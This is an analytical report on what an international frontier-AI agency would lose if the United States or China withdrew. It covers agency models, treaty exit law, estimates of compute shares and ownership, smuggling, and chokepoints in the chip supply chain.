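# What an international AI agency would lose if the United States or China left

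## What an AI agency would govern and what leaving it means

Since 2023, company founders, researchers and United Nations officials have backed creating an intergovernmental agency to set rules for frontier AI and check compliance. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. The agency's supporters disagree about what it should do. Some want it to send inspectors, others want it to write technical standards for national regulators to apply, and a few want it to enforce a ceiling on the size of AI training runs. Any of these agencies would rest on a treaty, which states can usually leave. How much the agency would lose if the United States or China left depends on what its rules apply to.

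### Why the rules usually aim at compute

Developers train a frontier model using software that repeatedly adjusts the model's hundreds of billions of numerical parameters as it processes very large amounts of data. Training requires specialised chips, and "compute" means the capacity of such chips to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. They usually measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

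Better algorithms also make models more capable, but chips are easier to track because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, while an algorithm can be sent abroad by email. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its verification scheme on AI chips because they are expensive and specialised and frontier development needs thousands of them. Because few firms make the chips, inspectors could register new ones at the source. For chips already in use, the scheme combines sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work and monitoring of power consumption, since a large cluster draws a lot of electricity.

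But compute is an imperfect measure of capability. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit in FLOP gets looser every year. Scher and colleagues therefore add restrictions on research, which they would check through interviews and whistleblowers. These restrictions are much harder to verify than a chip count.

### Three models for an agency

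The best-known model for an AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their agency would inspect and audit AI systems, test whether they meet safety standards and limit how widely developers may deploy them. The idea still has advocates, including a candidate for UN secretary-general, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (September 2026).

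Under this model, the agency's rules apply to the development of the most capable systems in particular laboratories and data centres. Inspectors need a state's consent to enter sites on its territory, so if that state left, they would immediately lose access to all of them.

Critics doubt that nuclear-style inspection can work for software. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* contrasts the scarce materials and state-run plants that the IAEA polices with AI models, which people can copy, modify and share across borders. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that he considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. This objection is strong against an agency that tries to track finished models, since a model's parameters fit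 on a few disks, but weaker against one that monitors training, which still takes buildings full of chips.

Regroup Playbook favors the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a model. More than 50 nations negotiated its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, in late 1944. The United States wanted open markets for its aircraft and airlines, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The delegates did not fully settle that dispute and left landing rights to bilateral deals. They did agree on weather reporting, air traffic control and pilot licensing, and ICAO now maintains shared standards in 19 technical annexes, which national regulators implement and enforce. An "ICAO for AI" would divide issues in the same way. Its members would share safety standards and a system for reporting incidents without blame, but leave export controls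 and access to compute to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions. Auditors could then test models against a common benchmark, which does not yet exist.

An AI agency would govern the supply of AI models and services, above all across borders. If a state left, the remaining members could still apply the common standard to models that its companies sell to them, much as a country can refuse landing rights to an unsafe foreign aircraft. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed a similar condition in a video message to a UN summit in November 2026, covered in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. But the remaining members would lose any say over the systems that the departed state's companies build and use at home, along with the incident reports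 from their laboratories.

The strictest model is a cap on training compute. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The draft also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

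An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a run achieves half of that, an unmonitored owner of 16 chips could reach the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

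A cap would govern every large training run and every sizeable holding of chips in the world, and one gap can undo the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are guesses from 2025 about a fast-moving field, but the argument does not depend on the exact numbers. A standards body that lacks a large member still improves the products it covers, whereas a cap may only hand the missing member the lead.

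### What exists at the end of 2026

No agency of these kinds existed at the start of December 2026. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement among countries. Neither has inspectors or the power to bind a state.

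Governments are talking about doing more. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Türkiye proposed a UN convention there, Singapore proposed a framework convention, and Finland and Norway led a declaration asking whether the world needs a new AI institution. On 23 November, at the close of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework is not a treaty or a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the closing declaration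 as a political appeal and reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue follows in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that it is still undecided who would have the power to enforce any rules.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, is the nearest thing to a standing intergovernmental organisation for AI. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July, and Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the number of signatories has since reached 38. WAICO's tasks are to help members exchange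 experience and technology, align their national strategies and run joint projects. They do not extend to inspecting data centres. No G7 or EU state was among the founders, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. The United States had still not joined in November, when China's ambassador urged it to do so, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

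### Coverage

The simplest measure of what an exit costs is the change in coverage, the share of the world's governed activity that falls under an agency's members. If *a*ᵢ is the amount of governed activity in state *i*, *A* is the world total and *M* is the set of members, then

C = (sum of *a*ᵢ over all *i* in *M*) / *A*.

When state *j* leaves, coverage falls from *C* to *C* − *a*ⱼ/*A*, and the agency loses a fraction (*a*ⱼ/*A*)/*C* of what it governed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members hold 80 percent of the world's frontier compute, including 50 percent held by one state. If that state leaves, coverage falls to 30 percent, and the agency loses five-eighths of what it governed.

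An AI agency is more exposed than most agencies to a major member leaving. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so its exit from a health agency would remove about 4 percent of the population the agency covers, apart from the loss of its money and expertise. Its share of AI compute is many times larger, so its exit from an AI agency would remove far more of what the agency governs.

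How much coverage the agency would lose when a state leaves depends on what one counts and where. Under Article 29 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty binds each party across its entire territory unless the treaty provides otherwise. By that rule, an American company's data centre in a remaining member state would stay covered after the United States left, but its data centres at home would not. If the treaty instead assigned compute to the state where the owner has its headquarters, the agency would lose coverage of both. A standards agency might reasonably count sales, in which case the departed state's exports to remaining members would still be covered.

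Coverage also doesn't measure whether members comply. For a compute cap, even the total can mislead, because 95 percent coverage is of little use if the other 5 percent includes a laboratory able to train a model past the limit.

### Exit, breach, suspension and never joining

An exit is a formal withdrawal, after which the state no longer has to follow the treaty's rules. A state in breach breaks the rules while still bound by them. Suspension puts the rules on hold without ending membership, and a state that never joined had no obligations under the treaty.

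The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets international law's default rules for all four. It has been in force since 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States is not a party, but it recognises the Convention's legal standing. Negotiators can replace most of the default rules with their own terms, and they usually do so for withdrawal.

Article 54 allows a state to withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no clause on withdrawal or termination, Article 56 bars a state from leaving unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 44, a state that withdraws must normally leave the whole treaty. It cannot keep its seat on the standards committee and drop the inspections unless the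 treaty permits this or the other parties agree. The Carnegie Endowment expects several overlapping institutions for AI rather than a single global body, in which case a state could leave one and remain in the others.

Article 62 lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. The state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. A government that cited a sudden jump in AI capability would have trouble showing that nobody foresaw it, because anyone who negotiates an AI treaty expects such jumps. It would also have to notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object.

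A lawful exit ends a state's future obligations from the date it takes effect, and the state may revoke its notice of withdrawal until then. The treaty continues among the remaining members, even if their number falls below the minimum needed for it to enter into force. An AI agency would therefore very likely survive legally.

The remaining members may be worse off after a lawful exit than after a breach. Article 60 lets them respond to a material breach by suspending or terminating the treaty together. If the breach radically changes every party's position, each of the others may also suspend its own obligations. Breaching a compute cap would probably qualify, because one state's secret training run changes the position of every state that has held back. A state that leaves lawfully commits no breach, so the others cannot use Article 60. Unless the treaty provides for this case or they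 withdraw too, they must keep observing the cap while the departed state trains whatever it likes. They could try to invoke Article 62 by arguing that their consent depended on the departed state's membership, but that article covers only unforeseen changes, and an exit clause is evidence that they foresaw an exit.

Suspension is milder. The parties need not perform the suspended obligations, but they must not obstruct a later return to them, which for an AI agency might mean keeping chip records intact. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that never joined unless that state consents. A state that leaves ends up in much the same legal position, but the agency has already seen its data centres, and other members may have accepted limits because that state did too.

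### The question in dispute

Views differ on how much an AI agency could still achieve if the United States or China left. One view is that either state would take so much of the governed activity with it that little worth governing would remain. Another is that much of the loss could be made up by allies with large amounts of compute and by states whose firms provide parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can soon replace. A third is that negotiators should build the agreement around the two leading states from the start and settle the terms of exit before either has a reason to leave.

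## Where frontier compute, chips and laboratories are

All three views start from the same facts about who holds compute. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models. It counts compute both by the country that receives the chips and by the company that owns them. The United States has a little over 70 percent by either count. China has about 10 percent by receiving country and about 5 percent by owning company.

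### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch can work mainly from customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains. For chips that never cross China's border, Epoch estimates domestic production instead and includes it in China's share.

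These figures describe deliveries since 2022, which may differ from what is running today. Servers can also enter one country and then be shipped to another, sometimes with false paperwork. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

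An older method adds up the known clusters of AI chips. Using it, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent. The data miss unreported sites, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures electrical power instead, puts China's share at about 11 percent. The American share is therefore fairly certain to be around three-quarters, while China's could be from about 10 to 15 percent, or somewhat higher if many of its clusters are unreported.

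China has about 18 percent of the world's chips, according to 何, but a smaller share of compute because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* accounts for differences in performance by measuring compute in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

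That conversion counts only arithmetic, but running an AI agent also takes memory and fast connections between chips. Epoch has a separate index that includes both. By that index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips provided about 73 percent of the agent capacity in mid-2026 but only 50 percent of the arithmetic. Chinese companies can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them, so H100-equivalents probably overstate how many agents China could run on the chips it has at home.

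The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. In April, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's total in two independent ways, by counting chips from every source and by working back from what Chinese models need. Both estimates came to about 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that the number is reliable only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much they rent or smuggle.

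### What allies hold

If the United States has 72 percent of compute and China about 10 percent, all other states share about 18 percent. India has 1.6 percent, according to the Indian news site ABP Live, which leaves roughly 16 percent for Europe, the Gulf states, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and everyone else. A single ally would need more than half of that 16 percent to match China. In the 2025 cluster data, the share held outside the United States and China is even smaller, at about 10 percent, and Epoch AI describes the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

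Figures that make the allies look stronger usually measure something other than AI compute. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), for example, charts installed servers of all kinds, most of them without AI chips. It shows 2.7 million in the United Kingdom, 2.5 million in Germany and 2.2 million in Japan, against 33.4 million in the United States and 21.2 million in China. By this count China has nearly two-thirds as many servers as the United States, but it has about a seventh as much AI compute.

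The Gulf states are the hardest to place because so much of their compute exists only as plans. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists 23.1 million H100-equivalents for the United Arab Emirates and 7.2 million for Saudi Arabia. The Emirati figure is too large to be consistent with Epoch's estimate for the entire world at the start of 2026, so the ranking must include sites that nobody has built yet. It also lists just 400,000 for China, a seventh of ChinaTalk's estimate. The Gulf projects could matter a great deal later if their owners finish them and the United States licenses the chips. For now, the Gulf states' compute is part of the 16 percent they share with everyone else.

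Relative to the size of their economies, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were the world's third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. He regards the region as a major smuggling hub, so some of these chips may have gone on to China.

Europe could raise its share, but mostly at the expense of the United States. Europe 2031 assumes that chip factories are already running close to full capacity, so building data centres in Europe would redirect chips rather than increase the supply. In its forecast, an ambitious European programme would lower the American share by around 9 percentage points and the Chinese share by around 1.5. The United States would still be far ahead of any other state, and its share of new compute is reportedly still growing.

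### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent and that their share was falling. Epoch combines chip sales with company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports of large purchases, then runs many simulations to see how much errors in the inputs could change the result. The published shares are the middle estimates from those simulations.

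The total American share must be higher than 71 percent. The five companies do not include CoreWeave, which rents out chips, or Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, which owns most of the compute it uses. In Epoch's data, a significant minority of compute belongs to unnamed "other" customers, some of whom are surely American. Ownership does not always mean sole control, because developers and outside investors own part of some data centres.

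The 5 percent figure for China is too low because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of China's total compute. On that estimate, the 5 percent figure includes only two-thirds of China's compute, and the true share was nearer 8 percent. The low and high estimates give shares of about 6 and 11 percent. Smuggling may therefore explain much of the difference between China's 5 percent share by ownership and its 10 percent share by location.

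The American figures of 72 and 71 percent are close partly by coincidence. The location figure includes chips in the United States owned by smaller American companies and foreign ones. The ownership figure excludes those but includes the five companies' data centres abroad, which Epoch AI describes as fairly common but has not yet measured. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports that in Malaysia alone, Amazon and Oracle have each invested $6 billion and Microsoft and Google $2 billion each, and that Google's parent company announced another $15 billion in early November. According to ABP Live, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced more than $67.5 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure in India. If Malaysia and India were members, a treaty based on territory would still cover these sites after a US exit.

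Chinese companies also rely on data centres abroad, but more often as tenants. American export controls keep them from importing the best chips, but long allowed them to rent the same chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that about 24 percent of China's compute would come from abroad by the end of 2026, three-quarters of it from Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the foreign share slightly lower, at roughly a fifth. ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third in April, which suggests that all these figures are quite uncertain.

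Rented compute matters more to Chinese laboratories than its overall share suggests, because rented chips are newer and sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China could use to train its most advanced models, equal to about 1.2 million H100s. Some Chinese companies have also built their own sites abroad. UA.News reports that Alibaba's cloud business has six data centres in Malaysia. ServerNews reports in *По бумагам всё чисто* that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, plans to have 960 megawatts of data centres there by 2027.

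The share of their compute that Chinese companies rent may soon shrink. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more compute than about 760 H100s provide. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce it. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could still rent chips there.

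### What the laboratories use

Most of the world's AI compute does not train frontier models. In May 2026, Epoch judged that frontier laboratories probably used less than half of it. The exact share is unknown because the companies seldom disclose how they divide their chips.

The five large owners use their chips in several ways, and Epoch AI cannot say which use is the largest. They rent some to outside customers, which is the main use of Oracle's AI chips. They use others in their own laboratories and to run products such as Google's search summaries and the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see at Google and Meta. The systems that rank posts now use large models, so an inspector who found a building full of busy AI chips could not tell from the outside whether they were training a frontier model or choosing posts and advertisements.

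OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI mostly rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams mostly use chips that belong to their parent companies. An agency inspecting training would therefore need access to the data centres of a few cloud companies as well as to the laboratories. A compute cap would also need rules for renting, since a laboratory could otherwise split a large training run among several providers.

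### Who trains the largest models

The main American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China's include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company, so a British inspector could visit its offices without gaining access to the data centres where Google trains its models.

As of August 2026, developers in the United States and China accounted for almost all the estimated training compute of the models in an Epoch database, according to a chart in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. The chart adds up the estimates by year of publication and developers' countries. The database covers only models that Epoch considers notable, and some estimates are rough because developers disclose little. But an unlisted frontier laboratory in a third country would need a very large cluster, which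 would be hard to miss.

Other states look somewhat stronger in a count of models, which gives a small model as much weight as a large one. In 2025, American developers released 104 notable language models and Chinese developers 62, according to Epoch data that MUFG reproduces. South Korea released 9, Europe 6 and the United Kingdom 2, together about 9 percent of the total. The largest training runs are also becoming too large for small developers to match. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a laboratory that started level with its leading competitors but kept its largest run the same size for two years would end up using about one-seventeenth of their compute.

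Sales would matter more to an agency modelled on ICAO, and China is further behind in sales. Its six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Revenue understates how many people use Chinese models, since many are cheap and their developers often let anyone download and run them for free. An agency that regulates sales would probably miss most of that free use.

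The gap in model quality is much smaller. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about six and a half months. This is close to the six months that Scher and colleagues assumed a Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused. The institute attributes part of China's success to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Such estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so they leave out those that laboratories have built but not released.

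Another common measure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. On this kind of scale, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56 percent of the time. Heffernan gives the gap as 2.7 percent, but percentages mean little here because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

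Voters on Arena mostly ask everyday questions, which are a poor test of the abilities an AI agency would worry about. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber operations. Because the size of the lead varies with the task, and the Arena gap has moved between near zero and a few percent since early 2025, a negotiator shouldn't plan around a lead of a particular number of months.

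Frontier AI also depends on people, who can move more easily than data centres. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen 89 percent since 2017 and 80 percent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If that continues, more of the people who could build a frontier laboratory will live in other countries, though they would still need to obtain chips.

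### Who makes the chips

No state makes advanced AI chips alone. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from minerals to finished services. It separates the positions a state holds through companies headquartered there from those it holds through production on its territory. Switzerland holds nine positions through its companies but only one through production, while Vietnam holds one through its companies and four through factories on its soil. Neither kind of position automatically gives the government control. An agency might use the two kinds differently, because a government can order its own companies to stop a sale anywhere, whereas a state that hosts a foreign factory can inspect or close the site.

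The United States leads the first step, chip design. Five designers account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. They are Nvidia, which is the largest, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and only Huawei is Chinese. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Broadcom, an American company, supplies Google's chips. Its shipments for Google doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about 70 percent of all the compute ChinaTalk estimates China had in April.

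Chip designers use specialised software, and three companies supply most of it. Synopsys and Cadence are American. The third is a software business owned by Germany's Siemens but based in the United States. The United States could restrict sales by all three.

The Dutch company ASML makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, and EUV light can draw finer lines because its wavelength is very short. ASML depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. It makes the machines' light source in California, which gives the US government some say over its sales. American companies, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron make machines for later steps such as depositing and etching layers.

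China has no EUV machines from ASML, but it has several hundred of the older deep ultraviolet type. Engineers can expose the same layer several times with these machines to print smaller features than a single exposure allows, but this costs more and causes more defects. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect this fleet to be able to print millions of high-end processors in 2026, which Huawei would turn into AI chips. Their forecast and Epoch's 4 percent measure different things, because a printed processor still needs memory and packaging, and its performance may be far below that of an Nvidia chip.

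Fabrication, the step in which factories turn wafers into processors, takes place mainly in Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors that Nvidia, AMD and Google design. South Korea's Samsung and America's Intel also run leading-edge factories, but neither has come close to replacing TSMC in AI chips. China's main producer is SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei.

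Some of this production now takes place in the United States. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced the first Blackwell wafer made there. Intel also makes processors in Arizona with its newest process. TSMC still makes most of its leading-edge chips in Taiwan, so American factories could not soon replace the Taiwanese ones. But if Taiwan cut off supply, American customers would still have some leading-edge production.

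Packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a base with very dense wiring, remains a weak point even for chips from the Arizona factories. TSMC leads here too, and nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so wafers made in Arizona usually have to go there before anyone can use them. Taiwan is therefore the best single place for a state to count new AI chips, but it isn't a member of the United Nations and would need some special arrangement to join an AI agency.

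The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips comes mainly from South Korea. HBM stacks memory chips on top of each other so that data can move faster. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron produce nearly all of it, and SK Hynix has been the largest supplier. Micron makes much of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. China's lack of good memory is one reason its chip output is so low. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

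Japan is strongest in materials. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm make most of the light-sensitive coatings that EUV lithography needs, and Shin-Etsu and Sumco are the largest makers of silicon wafers. Ajinomoto supplies an insulating film for the base under almost every high-end processor. China is strong further upstream, refining most of the world's gallium and rare earths. Gallium goes into other electronic components, and rare earths go into the magnets and polishing powders that chip factories use.

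The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Germany has indirect influence because Zeiss supplies the optics for the machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Each country's leverage depends on its market share and on how quickly another supplier could take over. That would take longest in EUV lithography, where ASML has no competitor. Memory buyers could shift orders among three companies, so a Korean decision to withhold HBM would have to bind both SK Hynix and Samsung, and buyers could still turn to Micron.

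### The measures together

| Measure | United States | China | Other states | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute supplied since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | About 18% together, including India with 1.6% | American share of new compute rising |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | At least 71% (five companies) | Just over 5%, or about 8% with smuggled chips | Not separately known | Five companies up from 63% in early 2024; Chinese share falling |
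| Compute that Chinese companies use abroad, late 2026 | Hosts an unknown amount | About 20–24% of its total | Southeast Asia hosts about three-quarters of it | Institute for Progress forecast 31% by the end of 2027; the November rule may reverse this |
| Compute that frontier laboratories use | Probably under half of the world total for all laboratories | No separate figure | No separate figure | Unclear |
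| Training compute of notable models | Nearly all, together with China | Nearly all, together with the United States | Very little | Largest runs growing about fourfold a year |
| Notable language models, 2025 | 104 | 62 | South Korea 9, Europe 6, United Kingdom 2 | One year only |
| Capability | Leads | About 6.5 months behind | No separate figure | Gap has fluctuated since early 2025 |
| AI chip design, 2026 | Nvidia is the largest designer | Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's | Small | Huawei could fall to about 1% of Nvidia by 2028 without foreign memory |
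| EUV lithography machines | Supplies the light source | None | Netherlands 100% | Stable |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC and Intel in Arizona | SMIC, with older machines | Mostly Taiwan, also South Korea | American output growing from a low base |
| Packaging of advanced AI chips | Little | Its own chips | Nearly all in Taiwan | Still concentrated |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron, with much production abroad | Little | Mostly South Korea | Three main suppliers |

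## The case that one leading state's exit would leave little to govern

Leicht puts this view most bluntly in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, writing that without the United States most international agreements on AI "would be a farce". An agreement about frontier models needs the United States because developers build most of them there. He considers the country a key player even in agreements about how people use AI.

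Other authors argue for the premises of this case. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control the chokepoints of frontier AI: compute, cloud services, model development and deployment. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to dangerous development has to cover every country, because if only the cautious stop, the others carry on. In a report quoted by Lawfare, the UN's advisory body on AI said that AI rules in general must be global to be effective. James Cleverly, then British foreign secretary, applied this reasoning to China before the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, he said Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding a leading AI nation.

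These authors mostly consider agreements that a leading state never joins, so applying their arguments to exit takes some further inference. One or two states hold most of the governed activity, so a single departure can free most of it from the rules. The harm that members wanted to prevent can then happen outside the agency. The other leading state also faces a rival working without limits, which gives it a reason to leave too. The amount of activity a departure frees can be calculated, but whether the rival follows depends on what each government wants and fears.

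### The coverage sum

Suppose every state is a member, so the agency covers all of the world's compute. The United States hosts 72 percent of that compute, China about 10 percent and all other states about 18 percent. If the United States leaves, coverage falls to 28 percent. If China leaves, it falls to about 90 percent, and if both leave, to about 18 percent.

Counting by owner gives a similar result. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's compute, so a US exit would leave at most 29 percent, and less once smaller American owners are counted. One of these, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centre capacity, according to Epoch AI. If CoreWeave and other American owners held another 10 percent, a number chosen only for illustration, a US exit would leave 19 percent. Foreign governments have tried to build up their own holdings through what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI"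 projects, which made up around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. Companies appear to own most of these projects, so an agency that counted by owner would have to check where each company is headquartered.

A Chinese exit would leave about 95 percent of compute covered by ownership, or about 92 percent if one includes smuggled chips.

Coverage of frontier training would fall most. In Poleg's chart, the United States and China account for nearly all of this training, so almost none would stay covered if both left. The effect of a single exit depends on each country's share. If the two divided training in the same ratio as chips, 72 to 10, the United States would have about 88 percent and China about 12 percent. This assumption is crude, partly because Chinese laboratories also train on rented chips abroad.

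| What the agency counts | Coverage after a US exit | After a Chinese exit | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute supplied since 2022, by location | 28% | 90% | 18% |
| Known chip clusters by location, May 2025 | About 25% | 85% | About 10% |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | At most 29% | 92–95% | At most 24% |
| Frontier training, if the two states divide it as they divide chips | About 12% | About 88% | Almost none |

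Judged by compute alone, a US exit would leave the agency relatively little to govern, but a Chinese exit would not. The 28 percent of the world's compute that would remain after a US exit came to over 4 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. Inspectors would still have many chips to count, but they would find few frontier training runs on them apart from those of Chinese laboratories.

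China would also matter more to the agency if the United States left. China has 10 percent of world compute, which would be more than a third of the 28 percent the agency still covered.

### Why one exit could prompt another

Coverage of 90 percent would not protect a compute cap. China's largest sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But the cap that Scher and colleagues propose is so low that even much smaller sites could exceed it. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at half its peak rate would pass their limit of 10^24 FLOP in just over two days. If China left, American laboratories would have to respect the limit while their Chinese competitors ignored it.

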